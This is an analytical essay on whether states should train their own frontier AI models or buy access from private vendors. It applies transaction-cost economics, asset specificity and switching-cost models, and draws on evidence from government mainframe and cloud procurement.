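# Should States Build Their Own Frontier AI Models or Depend on Private Vendors?

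## What a state is choosing between

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Governments use these models to answer citizens' questions, help with policy analysis and, in a few places, do national-security research. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, train nearly all frontier models, so a government that wants one has to decide how much to build itself and how much to buy. Economists call this a make-or-buy decision.

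The choice became urgent in 2026. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an American laboratory, showed that a government can fall out with a domestic supplier, and the US export controls of June made foreign buyers wonder whether Washington might cut them off. Spending on "sovereign AI" projects was already under way. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that these projects bring the chip designer Nvidia roughly $30 billion, about 14 per cent of its revenue.

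### What a frontier model consists of

Building a frontier model requires a data centre with power, cooling and a great many specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The developer uses these chips for pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio while software adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

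Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that weights are what economists call non-rival, meaning that a second user can run a copy without taking anything from the first. Chips are rival, because capacity used by one user is unavailable to others. A state can therefore obtain good weights for free and still lack the chips to run them.

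Post-training follows pre-training and turns the raw model into one that follows instructions and behaves as its developer wants. It needs less computing than pre-training but a lot of human labour. The developer then has to serve the model, which means running its weights on chips every time a user sends a request. The developer also has to build applications around the model, with features such as a chat window, filters and a connection to an agency's files. The result is a system, such as ChatGPT, built around a model, such as GPT-5. A ministry can own the system its staff use without owning the model inside it.

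Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, describes AI as five layers (energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications), and *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) adds that a small number of firms hold most of each. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) count seven layers, including data, skilled people and governance. Skilled people belong on the list because, as Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments on large language models, a state can buy hardware but cannot easily buy the software that coordinates a very large training run, or find the few engineers who can write it. Members of that team led or co-led two public models, SEA-LION in Singapore and Apertus in Switzerland, so they know the work first-hand but also have a stake in the idea that public models are worth building.

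A state can own its data and applications and, if it has the money, power stations and data centres. Song and colleagues, though, count only 32 countries with AI-specific data centres, and place about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Nearly every state, including the United States, has to buy its advanced chips, because Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. A state can train its own model weights, license a vendor's or download a set that a developer has released. Because a state's control can differ from layer to layer, any claim to "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a state can keep using and governing by its own decision, needs to specify the layers it covers. A ministry may, for example, have complete control of its data and data centre but none over the model.

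### Five routes to a model

Lu and colleagues sort the options into buying, building and hybrids of the two. Ordering them by how much control the state gains is more useful here.

The easiest way for a state to use a frontier model is through an API (application programming interface), which lets an agency's software send requests to a model on the vendor's machines. The agency pays by the token, a word or part of a word, and needs almost no hardware. But its data has to leave government networks, and the vendor keeps the weights and chips and can change the model or stop serving it.

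A dedicated instance in a government-approved cloud gives the agency its own running copy of the model. The version does not change unexpectedly, and sensitive data stays in a controlled environment. This can cost less than metered access for heavy, steady use, but it costs more for light use. How much control the state gets depends on who runs the cloud. Meinhardt and colleagues found that US companies operate some of these clouds themselves, with extra controls such as encryption keys that only the customer holds. Local firms operate others on US technology, as the French venture Bleu does with Microsoft's. A few have no connection to the vendor's global network, though doubts remain about how complete the separation is. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues reasonably read as an admission that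 they could face such an order.

A state can license a vendor's model weights and run them in its own facility. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a government supercomputer on a classified network, which researchers at three US nuclear security laboratories share. A copy of the weights has to be on the machine, which makes it much harder for the vendor to cut off access remotely than with an API. But the state does not own the model, and a licence can expire, forbid changes or require further payment for updates. The laboratory's announcement does not include the licence terms. Lu and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which the state licenses a base model and does the post-training itself, on its own data.

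An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public. A state can take such a model, train it further on text in the national language or on its own statutes, and keep a result that nobody can recall. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) bases its case for open weights in government on this, since the vendor of a closed model can always modify or withdraw the service. The argument holds for the copy the state already has, but the state has no claim on the next version and inherits training choices that it often cannot inspect. Still, adapting an open model takes far less computing than training a new one. In figures compiled by Lu and colleagues, Switzerland's Apertus-70B took about 6 million GPU-hours to train from scratch, while Singapore's adaptation of Meta's Llama at the same size took about 76,000, roughly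 one-eightieth.

Training from scratch gives the state full control at the model layer: the data, the design, the weights and the right to change any of them. It also makes the state responsible for all the costs and mistakes. Lu and colleagues, who might be expected to favour this route, call full pre-training extremely costly and suggest that governments short of money or experts adapt open models instead. The SEA-LION team trained its first version from scratch, then built the next two on other developers' open models.

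States can mix these routes. An agency can keep its files in its own database and have a commercial model use them to answer questions, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. SkillsFuture Singapore does this with 30,000 customer cases a quarter. This approach protects the files but gives the agency no more control over the model. A state with a public model can also use commercial ones. Singapore and Switzerland don't make their own models compulsory, and commercial models handle much of the ordinary work.

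### What counts as building

Lu and colleagues define building a model as having strategic ownership and control over how it develops, whoever does the work. A ministry can do the work in-house, or a public laboratory or university can do it, as with Apertus, which was built using Switzerland's publicly funded Alps supercomputer. A state-owned firm or a joint venture that the government controls can also do it. The definition also covers private firms, provided the government has enough influence to make them put national objectives first.

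The definition of building is harder to apply when private firms are involved. In 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral AI, a French model developer, and the German software company SAP to supply AI to public administration. Lu and colleagues list it as an example of building and later as a hybrid. The inconsistency is understandable, because legal form does not settle whether a state is building or buying. A better test is who decides what the agreement leaves open, such as whether to retrain the model, what it may refuse to do, and who else may use it. The government is building if it makes these decisions, even through a company, and buying if the company makes them, even if the government owns some of the shares.

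### Transaction costs and incomplete contracts

Lu and colleagues offer seven perspectives for choosing among the routes: sovereignty; privacy, safety and security; cost; economic and regional development; resources and sustainability; fit with national language, law and culture; and how costs and capabilities change over time. The last gives states reasons both to wait and to start early. Training gets cheaper, which favours buying now and building later. But skill comes from practice, so a state that waits accumulates what they call "capability debt" and finds it harder to catch up. They recommend small early projects to keep the option of building open, but do not estimate which effect is larger.

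They also don't weigh the seven perspectives against each other, and they split one worry, dependence on a vendor, across several of them. A vendor's decision to suspend service appears under sovereignty, a price rise after an agency has come to depend on the vendor appears under operating costs, and the expense of leaving has its own entry. Economists who study make-or-buy decisions treat all three as one problem.

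In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. He answered that using a market has its own costs. His Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), lists the costs of discovering prices, negotiating, drawing up contracts, inspecting and settling disputes. These are called transaction costs, which also include the costs of enforcing and changing an agreement, and they are separate from the cost of production. Someone hiring a builder for a new kitchen, for example, incurs them when collecting quotes and arguing over the plumbing.

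His reasoning about where a firm should stop making and start buying carries over to states. Write M for the cost of producing something in-house and G for the cost of managing that work; write P for a supplier's price and T for the transaction costs of dealing with the supplier. Making pays when

M + G < P + T.

The cost of making a frontier model (M) usually far exceeds the price of buying access to one (P), because a vendor spreads the cost of a training run over all its customers and a state training only for itself cannot. The case for building therefore rests mostly on the costs of contracting with a vendor (T) and on benefits that have no market price, such as being able to act in a crisis without anyone's permission. The cost of managing the work in-house (G) also needs scrutiny, because Coase relied on competition to punish a firm that makes something worse than it could buy, whereas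 a ministry can go on funding a poor model for years.

Part of T comes from uncertainty about the future. Coase observed that the longer a contract runs, the less a buyer can say in advance about what the supplier should do, so the parties describe the service in general terms and leave the details until later. A contract is incomplete when it cannot specify what happens in every future situation, which leaves some matters to later bargaining or to whoever holds control. For example, a builder replacing a kitchen might open the wall and find rotten joists, when the contract only sets a price for cupboards. The old kitchen has already been torn out, so the owner has to negotiate the price of the repair without a working kitchen.

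In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI committed to deploying "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, and by August 2025 the model running there was o3. Naming only the model family was sensible because, according to Lu and colleagues, the major vendors replace or retire versions within months to roughly a year. But a contract cannot specify how next year's model will behave on an agency's work, because nobody has seen that model yet.

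In Coase's account, the buyer decides the details a contract leaves open, much as an employer directs an employee within agreed limits. Under an ordinary API contract, the vendor decides most of them, such as when to retire a version or what new safeguards to add. Coase thought open details mattered little for commodities, where the parties can state the main items beforehand, and a good deal more for services. Vendors meter tokens like a commodity, but the state gets something much closer to a service.

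### Three kinds of buyer

The same contract can have very different consequences depending on which state signs it. The United States and China host the leading laboratories. A host state can regulate its vendors, sue them in its own courts and change the laws they work under, so its difficulties are mainly with the company.

A rich state without such laboratories, such as Japan, Switzerland, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, can pay for data centres and some training of its own. (France, home of Mistral, comes closest to being a host.) When it buys frontier AI, it must deal with the vendor's government as well as the vendor. For example, the Emirates secured access to US frontier computing by accepting export controls and limits on collaboration with China, according to Song and colleagues.

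A state counts as small here if its resources are small relative to the cost of a training run, whatever its population, so Iceland and Kenya both qualify. Iceland offered OpenAI national-language data in exchange for access. Much of a small state's practical choice is between two kinds of dependence that Song and colleagues distinguish. In one, the state negotiates and gets joint development or technology transfer in return. In the other, it takes a system whole and has little capacity to modify or audit it. India and Brazil fit none of the three groups well. They cannot match the hosts' spending, but their large markets give them bargaining power that Switzerland lacks.

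Open-weight models are free to download, but they help small states less than one might expect. Around 160 countries have no AI-specific data centre, so they will often have to run these models on rented machines in another country's jurisdiction.

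## Asset specificity: which AI investments are tied to one supplier

Coase showed that using a market has costs, but he did not explain which transactions would have high ones. Critics could therefore complain that anyone can defend any arrangement after the fact by pointing to some transaction cost. In *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979), the American economist Oliver Williamson tried to fix this by naming three features that determine how hard a transaction is to manage by contract: how uncertain the future is, how often the parties deal with each other, and how much they invest in things that are useful only in that relationship. He thought these investments were probably the most important feature and the least well understood.

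Asset specificity is the degree to which an investment loses value if the relationship behind it ends. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) gives the example of Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its capacity in 1919 to make car bodies for General Motors. If General Motors had stopped buying, switching that capacity to another carmaker would have taken Fisher time and money.

Buyers also become tied to one supplier. Many suppliers may compete for a contract at first, but once the winner has invested and learned how the buyer works, the losers are no longer close substitutes. The competition becomes a negotiation between two parties, a change Williamson calls the fundamental transformation. Uncertainty matters because this change would be harmless if the contract covered everything that could happen later. Frequency is harder to interpret. A state that uses a model every day can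 justify the expense of special staff and procedures for managing the vendor, but a vendor that expects repeat business also has a reputation to protect.

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Williamson distinguishes four kinds of specificity, each with its own remedy. Site specificity arises when two facilities sit side by side and neither can move, so one owner usually holds both. Physical specificity applies to equipment such as a die that stamps one component. The buyer can own the die and, if the supplier becomes difficult, take it back and invite new bids. Human specificity comes from learning on the job, and favours employing people over contracting with them. Dedicated assets are ordinary capacity that a supplier adds only to serve one large customer. Buyers rarely take these over, and the parties more often protect themselves by making sure both have something to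 lose.

### When making beats buying

An independent supplier keeps its own profits, so it works hard to cut costs but also resists any change that would cost it money. This resistance hardly matters for standard goods, because a buyer who dislikes the supplier's terms can go elsewhere. *Strategizing, Economizing, and Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1991) distinguishes the adjustments that buyers and sellers can make separately, in response to prices, from those they have to make together. The more specific the assets, the more adjustments have to be made together. Two firms have to haggle over each one, while a manager can decide within a single organisation. Governance costs therefore rise with specificity both within organisations and in markets, but faster in markets. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Tadelis and Williamson, 2012) cites Boeing, which outsourced work on its 787 on an unprecedented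 scale, ran into serious delays when suppliers put their own problems first, and bought the fuselage supplier in 2009.

Producing something in-house has drawbacks, mainly weaker incentives and more bureaucracy. Tadelis and Williamson argue that a buyer cannot avoid them by acquiring its supplier and promising to interfere only when that helps. In their view, nobody can rely on such a promise, because the new owner controls the accounts and can always claim that interference was justified. A ministry that took over an AI laboratory and promised to leave it alone would have the same problem.

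Williamson's 1985 book turns all this into a rule, which he and Michael Riordan developed more formally in a paper the same year. Let ΔC be the extra production cost of making something rather than buying it, and ΔG the extra governance cost. In the terms of Coase's inequality, ΔC is M − P and ΔG is G − T. A buyer should make when

ΔC + ΔG < 0.

Both terms fall as specificity rises. ΔG starts out positive, because running a department to produce something standard wastes management effort, and drops below zero as dealing with an outside supplier gets harder. ΔC is large for standard goods, since a supplier can pool many customers' orders, and shrinks towards zero for a good that only one buyer wants. Williamson assumes ΔC never becomes negative, so nobody should make something in-house just to save on production costs. Doing so is worthwhile only when problems with contracts are bad enough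 to outweigh ΔC.

A general-purpose frontier model is close to the worst case for a state to build itself, because the same weights can serve every customer. The cost gap between building and buying (ΔC) is narrower for a model built around one state's language or secrets, which a vendor could sell to few others. It is also narrower for a state that would use the model heavily, so the United States starts nearer to the threshold for building than Iceland. A state could try to shrink ΔC by building at full scale and selling access to other governments. Williamson considers the same idea for firms and doubts that rivals would agree to depend on a competitor's plant. Many governments would surely hesitate for the same reason.

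In the rule, ΔG accounts for lock-in, hold-up, foreign cut-offs and weak oversight, and ΔC accounts for the cost of training a model and keeping it current.

Tadelis and Williamson also offer a small numerical model, in which specificity is the probability that no other supplier can step in when something goes wrong, and incompleteness is the probability that the contract will need renegotiating. In their worked example, the buyer should produce in-house when the two multiplied together exceed 0.5. If the chance of renegotiation is 90 per cent and the chance of having no replacement is 60 per cent, the result is 0.54 and the buyer should produce in-house. If the chance of having no replacement falls to 40 per cent, the result is 0.36 and the buyer should buy. The 0.5 threshold comes from the numbers they chose and has no wider meaning, but the multiplication is useful because it shows that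 lowering one probability can offset a high value of the other. Contracts for AI are bound to be very incomplete, so a state that wants to keep buying safely has to make sure that another supplier can step in.

### A quasi-rent in numbers

The quasi-rent is the value of an investment in its present use minus its value in the next best use, and it is the part the other side can bargain for. Suppose an agency has spent $100 million on building a vendor's model into its work, and that the result is worth what it cost. It spent $60 million of this on cleaning up files, setting access rules, preparing secure servers and writing tests, all of which would serve equally well with another vendor's model. The other $40 million paid for prompts, code written for this vendor's interface and security approval for this particular model. An agency that switched would have to pay for those again, so the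 quasi-rent is

100 − 60 = $40 million.

If a rival offers the old terms, the vendor could raise its charges by almost $40 million over the life of the system before the agency would be better off switching. How much of that the vendor would get depends on the bargaining.

The quasi-rent depends on the agency's alternatives. If no other vendor were available, the agency might salvage $10 million by using its organized files for ordinary search, and the quasi-rent would be $90 million. A foreign buyer can easily overlook this. If all its potential vendors are American, one company can bargain for $40 million, but the US government can bargain for closer to $90 million.

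Quasi-rents on AI investments also shrink quickly. Vendors keep retiring model versions, so an agency has to redo some of its prompts and tests even if it stays with the same vendor. The vendor gains no leverage from work the agency would have to repeat anyway.

### Going through the layers

The table applies the same test to each thing a state might pay for. An investment specific to the state may be worthless to anyone else, but a model vendor can't use it as leverage, because the state keeps it after switching vendors.

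| Investment | Mainly specific to | What survives a change of model vendor |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chips | Neither | Nearly everything, if the state owns them |
| Data centre | The state | Building, power and cooling |
| Security accreditation | Both | Approval of the hosting, not of the model |
| Prompts and agent tooling | Partly the vendor | Links to files and workflows; prompts need rework |
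| Evaluations | The state | Nearly everything |
| Fine-tuned weights, closed model | The vendor | The training examples only |
| Fine-tuned weights, open model | The state | The whole model |
| Staff skills | Mostly neither | Most of what people know |
| Data | The state | Everything, if the state can export it |

The most expensive investments, chips and data centres, are the least specific to a model vendor. A general-purpose GPU can run any model whose weights the state holds, and the state can rent it out or resell it. But it ties the state to the chip's designer, because software written for one make of chip usually needs work before it runs well on another. A data centre can't be moved, but it can host any vendor's model. If a vendor builds one mainly to serve a government, the data centre is a dedicated asset, and the vendor stands to lose if the government leaves and no other customers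 come.

With accreditation, the state creates the specificity through its own rules. Erik German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe…*, reports that until the 2026 dispute, Anthropic's Claude was one of the few large language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks. Claude reached those networks through a 2024 deal with the software company Palantir, which ran the secure platform, and Amazon Web Services, which ran the underlying cloud. The same platform and cloud could host another company's model, but Claude's approval could not transfer to it. A private firm could have chosen among several good models at the time, while an officer on a classified network had very few. The vendor's investment is also specific, because approval for classified networks earns little from customers other than the government.

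A state can reduce this kind of specificity fairly cheaply by approving a second AI model before it needs one. A theoretical paper by Ellingsen and Miettinen (2026) supports this idea. In their analysis of a market with a single buyer, competition survives after suppliers have entered if entry is cheap enough, which sometimes requires the buyer to sponsor it. A state could do this by paying for a rival's accreditation. Ellingsen and Miettinen also find that the buyer should own the asset if it is expected to earn most in the buyer's favourite use, and otherwise contract with an independent supplier. This reasoning favours contracting for a frontier model, which earns most by serving customers worldwide, but it might favour state ownership of a model for intelligence work.

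Much of the tooling on classified networks is already separate from the model. German describes retrieval-augmented systems that give a commercial model only the passages an analyst has clearance to see. One such product, Ask Sage, gives users a single interface to several approved models, and 14,000 teams in 27 US agencies subscribe to it. This makes the model easier to replace, but it also adds a new supplier to depend on, whose ownership can change. The analytics company BigBear.ai bought Ask Sage for $250 million. Prompts are less portable than documents because people word them by trial and error on one model. Agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, are probably less portable still, since small differences in behaviour can accumulate across steps.

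Evaluations are sets of tests for judging whether a model does a job well enough. An agency can make its own from real cases with known answers. These are the nearest thing in AI to Williamson's dies, because a buyer that owns them can give any vendor the same test and reopen the bidding. If the vendor owns them, the agency cannot check independently whether a rival would do as well. Evaluations seem to me the clearest case of something a state should make for itself, even if it buys everything else.

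Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own examples. If an agency fine-tunes a closed model through the vendor's service, the new weights normally stay on the vendor's machines, so the agency loses them if it changes vendors. An agency that fine-tunes an open-weight model keeps the new weights, and no company can charge it for continuing to use them. It will still have to repeat the work when it moves to a better base model, because the fine-tuning is specific to the old one.

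Most of what officials learn about checking one model's answers applies to any model. Know-how that the state lacks is a harder problem. In a 1979 paper, Williamson retells the philosopher Michael Polanyi's account of watching a new imported machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary. For a whole year it failed to produce a single flawless bulb, although an identical machine was working well in Germany. A government with the right chips and a good set of weights could likewise struggle for a long time to use them well. The textbook remedy is to employ the experts, but engineers who can train frontier models are valuable to every laboratory. Because their skills are not specific to the state, it has to match what the laboratories pay.

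A state's data stays useful whichever model the state uses. The exception is data that the state uses to bargain with a vendor, such as the language data Iceland offered to OpenAI. Once the vendor has trained a model on the data, it cannot easily remove the data's influence, so the state can offer that data to that vendor only once.

### Are the models themselves interchangeable?

If rival models were perfect substitutes, most of the worry about vendors would disappear. Klotz (2026) comes fairly close to this view in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*. He argues that companies using AI to build their own software are only mildly dependent on AI providers, because several offer comparable capabilities and the finished code is portable.

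But other points in the same paper count against it. Klotz notes that a model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so users need a layer of checking, and that model capabilities often change from one quarter to the next. Two models with the same average score may fail on different cases, and an agency has to find out which ones before it relies on the new model. How interchangeable models are therefore depends on how much checking the job needs. An official who uses a model to draft letters, and reads every letter, can change models in an afternoon. A ministry whose AI agent assesses benefit claims would have to rerun all its tests, and possibly defend the new results in court. An agency on a classified network with one approved model has no alternative to switch to, however good other models are.

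Foreign buyers also face the risk that a supplier's government will restrict access to its models. Having two American models to choose from may protect a Swiss ministry very well against a price rise by either company, but it would not help if the US government restricted both. In that case, a Chinese or open-weight model would be a better substitute, even if it were somewhat less capable.

Masten (1986) points out that specificity is often a choice, and that the hazards of contracting may lead the parties to pick more standard designs or to invest less than they otherwise should. An agency can write its software to use only features that every vendor offers, but it then gives up whatever its preferred model does best. That may be worthwhile for a system meant to last ten years but not for a six-month pilot. Williamson predicts that when a firm both makes and buys the same item, the version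 it makes will be more specialised. Singapore fits this prediction, with a public model for the region's languages alongside commercial ones.

### What AI-written code changes

Klotz mainly argues that coding agents make building in-house worthwhile at a lower level of asset specificity. Software that fits one organisation used to require a large team, but a small team with AI agents can now write much of it. His paper is conceptual and contains no data on organisations that have tried this. Some of the evidence he cites on the limits of AI-written code dates from 2024, which is too old to establish what current systems can do. His point about upkeep is more durable. By a common rule of thumb, operating and maintaining software accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of its lifetime cost, and although AI can now do part of that work, someone still has to govern the system and answer for its failures.

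Cheap code favours a state making its own applications but buying the model. It lowers the cost of building the applications, which reduces ΔC at that layer, and the cost of converting them to another vendor's model, which makes the model contract less specific. In the example above, suppose that $25 million of the $40 million went on code and prompts and $15 million on security approval. If AI agents could redo the code and prompts for $5 million, the quasi-rent would fall from $40 million to $20 million, most of it for security approval, which the state controls.

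But Klotz notes that the coding agent is usually a vendor's product as well, so an organisation that builds this way still depends on an AI company and lets that company see its requirements and source code. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, with some loss of quality. Vendors can also use the same coding tools to build features that make leaving harder.

### Evidence from other kinds of contract

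Economists have tested the theory mostly on firms. Klotz reports that a 2009 review of 191 articles on IT outsourcing found that asset specificity, strategic importance and uncertainty most consistently predicted whether firms outsourced. But Coase himself eventually concluded that specificity was irrelevant.

*Contracting for Government Services*, a 2007 working paper by Levin and Tadelis that became a journal article in 2010, combined surveys of 1,043 US cities covering 64 services, from towing to policing. City employees alone provided 60 per cent of the services, private contractors had at least some part in 20 per cent, and other public agencies provided 12 per cent under contract. Levin and Tadelis also asked 23 city managers to rate 30 of the services on how hard it is to measure quality, how unpredictable the work is, and how hard it would be to replace the contractor. They combined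 these ratings into an index of contracting difficulty, which ranked police work as the hardest service to contract for and towing and meter reading as the easiest.

When a service was one standard deviation harder to contract for, cities were about eight percentage points less likely to use a private contractor, a drop of roughly 40 per cent from the average of 20 per cent. Cities also kept more services in-house when residents were sensitive to quality. Legal work was an exception, because cities often contracted it out even though it is hard to specify. Levin and Tadelis suggest that this is because cities pay lawyers for their time rather than for results. A state could pay outside AI engineers in the same way.

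This is good evidence that governments respond to ΔG, but it applies only partly to AI. The three ratings moved together so closely that Levin and Tadelis could not separate the danger of being stuck with a contractor from the difficulty of measuring its work, so the result does not isolate the effect of asset specificity. The data also show what cities chose, which may differ from what would have served them best. Most important, city services rely heavily on labour and their equipment is seldom peculiar to one city, so a town that falls out with its waste contractor can hire drivers and buy trucks. Replacing an AI vendor with its own model is much harder for a state, because ΔC is vastly larger. The study therefore supports the claim that governments tend to provide a service themselves when it is hard to contract for, but it does not show that this difficulty is enough to justify training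 a frontier model.

As contracts got harder, the largest cities reduced their use of private firms by 13.7 percentage points, and more than half of that shift went to their own employees. The smallest cities turned almost entirely to other public bodies, such as the county or a neighbouring town. A small state that distrusts its vendors but cannot afford its own model could similarly share one with other governments.

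## Lock-in: how switching costs build up and who pays them

A switching cost is what a buyer must spend or lose to replace one supplier with another. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a buyer with a supplier it would not choose if it were starting over. The agency in the earlier example had nothing tied up in its vendor's model when it signed the contract, but its dependence grew with use until it had $40 million tied up.

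A government department usually becomes locked in through steps that each seem sensible. A vendor offers a chatbot for almost nothing, so the department tries it without holding a serious competition. Staff like it, and the IT office connects it to the document store and the case files. Over the next year, people write prompts, save projects and learn which answers to distrust. Meanwhile, nobody maintains the alternatives. The incumbent knows that when the contract comes up for renewal, a rival will have to beat its price by more than the cost of redoing all this work.

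Switching costs include learning costs and transactional costs, which Farrell and Klemperer (2007) distinguish in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*. A department that has learned to use two vendors' models can switch between them without relearning either, but it has a transactional cost, such as moving its files, every time it switches. Vendors can also create switching costs by contract, for example by offering a rebate to customers who stay, so that leaving costs the buyer money even when it has nothing to rebuild.

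### A two-period model

The core model in Farrell and Klemperer has two identical vendors, one buyer and two contract periods. Serving the buyer costs a vendor c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. Switching vendors between periods costs the buyer s. Neither vendor can commit in the first period to a price for the second.

The way to solve it is to start from the renewal. The vendor that lost the first contract can offer a price as low as c₂, but the buyer would also have to pay s to move. The incumbent can therefore keep the buyer by charging just under

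p₂ = c₂ + s.

Both vendors can see this coming when they bid for the first contract. Winning is worth an extra s later, so each is willing to lose up to s now, and competition pushes the opening price down to

p₁ = c₁ − s.

Suppose a vendor's cost is $100 million in each of two periods and the buyer's switching cost is $60 million. At renewal, a rival offers $100 million, so the incumbent can charge up to $160 million. Vendors anticipate this, and the opening price falls to $40 million. The buyer pays $200 million in total, the same as if switching were free. In effect, the vendor lends the buyer $60 million and collects it at renewal. This works even if the buyer doesn't look ahead, because the vendors do. A high renewal price alone therefore doesn't show that a government made a bad deal.

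The figure of 160 also depends on the rival having nothing to gain after the second period. In a longer relationship, a rival will offer a departing customer the same low opening price it offers a new one. Farrell and Klemperer give a version with free entry, in which φ is the chance that a customer is still in the market next period and δ is the value today of a dollar next period. New customers pay c − φδs and existing ones pay c + (1 − φδ)s. If φδ is 0.9, the opening price is 46 and every later price is 106. The incumbent cannot charge more than 106, because the customer could switch for 60 and pay a rival's opening price of 46. The 54 the buyer saves at the start is worth exactly as much as the extra 6 it pays in every later period.

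### When the buyer ends up worse off

The buyer breaks even only if vendors compete hard for the first contract. Suppose only one vendor has security approval when the department signs, and it charges the full 100. By renewal a second vendor has approval too, but the incumbent can still charge 160. The department pays 260 in total, 60 more than it would have without switching costs.

Opening prices also have a floor. With a switching cost of 130, competition would push the opening price to −30, so the vendor would pay the department to use its product. Vendors rarely do that, partly because, as Farrell and Klemperer note, very low prices attract customers who leave when the offer ends. Vendors may spend the money on sales and marketing instead. If the department pays nothing at first and 230 at renewal, it pays 30 more in total than it would have with an opening price of −30.

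Paying by the unit causes a further loss, because buyers use too much while the price is low and too little once it is high. A department might use a chatbot for work that barely needs it in the first year, then ration it in the third, even for tasks where it is worth more than it costs to run. An incumbent vendor can also profit by lowering quality, for instance by cutting back on support. Fixing the renewal price in advance does not prevent this.

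The model leaves out a problem specific to governments. The official who signs the first contract gets the saving in that year's budget, and someone else has to fund the renewal. The same overcharge also costs a foreign government more than it costs the vendor's home country. When a US agency overpays an American company, some of the money comes back in tax and the rest stays in the country. When Switzerland overpays the same company, it loses nearly all of the money.

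Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices and profits on balance, because vendors with many locked-in customers compete less fiercely for new ones. Their conclusion rests mainly on theory and is supported by a laboratory experiment, but they knew of no convincing field evidence on profits.

In the simple model, a buyer can avoid the cycle by asking for both prices at the start. A vendor bidding for the two periods together would offer any split that adds up to 200, and the department could plan for it. This is difficult with AI because neither side knows what model the department will be buying in the second period.

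### Mainframes in the 1970s

Federal computer purchasing provides some of the best early evidence. In *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, Greenstein (1993) asked whether US agencies tended to buy their next mainframe from their existing vendor. In the working-paper version, Greenstein (1990) used more than 550 purchases made between 1972 and 1983, at sites that had previously used one vendor or none, to estimate how a site's existing equipment and needs affected its chances of choosing each of the five largest suppliers.

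Greenstein found that a vendor was more likely to win again if its system was already on site. The size of the site's investment with that vendor mattered surprisingly little. If the same holds for AI, a small trial could give a vendor much of the advantage of a large deployment. But Greenstein cautioned that his data could not separate switching costs from satisfaction, so an agency may stay because leaving is expensive or because the product suits it.

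In surveys of private companies, about 90 per cent of IBM's customers stayed with it, against 60 to 80 per cent for other vendors. Federal agencies left IBM far more often. Greenstein found that much of the difference came from IBM's own products, though many people blamed politics because Jack Brooks, the congressman whose committee oversaw these purchases, had a reputation for obstructing orders from IBM. Agencies with the old 1400 series had few compatible upgrades, so they had to convert their software whichever vendor they chose. Agencies with the newer 360 and 370 machines could upgrade without converting their software, and they chose IBM about as often as other vendors' customers stayed with their existing vendor.

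The bidding rules raised the question of how much weight to give switching costs, which AI buyers will face too. Agencies typically estimated the cost of switching and added it to a rival's bid. In the example above, they would compare the incumbent's 160 with the rival's 100 plus 60. Agencies complained that the General Services Administration (GSA), which supervised large purchases, gave these costs too little weight and forced them into unnecessary switches. Critics replied that counting the costs in full shut out competition. Both sides had a point, because counting the switching cost gives the right answer for the purchase at hand but also shows the incumbent how much it can charge without losing the contract. A buyer that sometimes ignores the cost will waste money on some switches but bargain better on its other purchases.

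In *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors*, Greenstein (1995) reviewed federal agencies' own studies of conversion costs and concluded that lock-in clearly mattered in several well-documented cases, but that it was uncertain how far this applied to the rest. In *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, Greenstein (1995) found that long experience with an incumbent vendor was one influence on whether an agency held a competition at all.

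Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), however, tested vendor lock-in as an explanation of which organisations replaced mainframes with networks of smaller machines, and when, and rejected it. They used data on more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States. They explained the pattern mainly by what they call co-invention, the work that users do to fit a new technology to their organisation. A ministry that is slow to leave its AI vendor may likewise be held back mostly by the effort of redesigning its own work, which it would face even if the replacement were a model the state had built itself.

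### Clouds: fees, free upgrades and a cancelled contract

Cloud customers switch providers even less than mainframe customers did. In the final decision of its cloud investigation, published in July 2025, the UK Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched in a year. Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of the UK market for cloud infrastructure. The authority drew on customer evidence and the providers' data and internal documents. It attributed the lack of switching to technical differences between clouds and to egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out. It also objected to Microsoft's licensing, which makes some widely used Microsoft software, such as Windows Server, more expensive to run on a rival's cloud.

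Both companies disputed the findings. A low switching rate could also mean that customers are satisfied, a problem Greenstein faced too. The licensing finding is harder to attribute to customer satisfaction, because that switching cost comes from Microsoft's price list rather than a technical obstacle. Egress fees probably matter less than the attention they get would suggest. In early 2024 the three largest American providers stopped charging them to customers who were leaving altogether, but those customers still had to rewrite software that depended on the old provider's services. The authority recommended further investigations that could lead to binding rules for both companies. A state without a large cloud provider of its own can therefore still regulate the ones that sell in its market.

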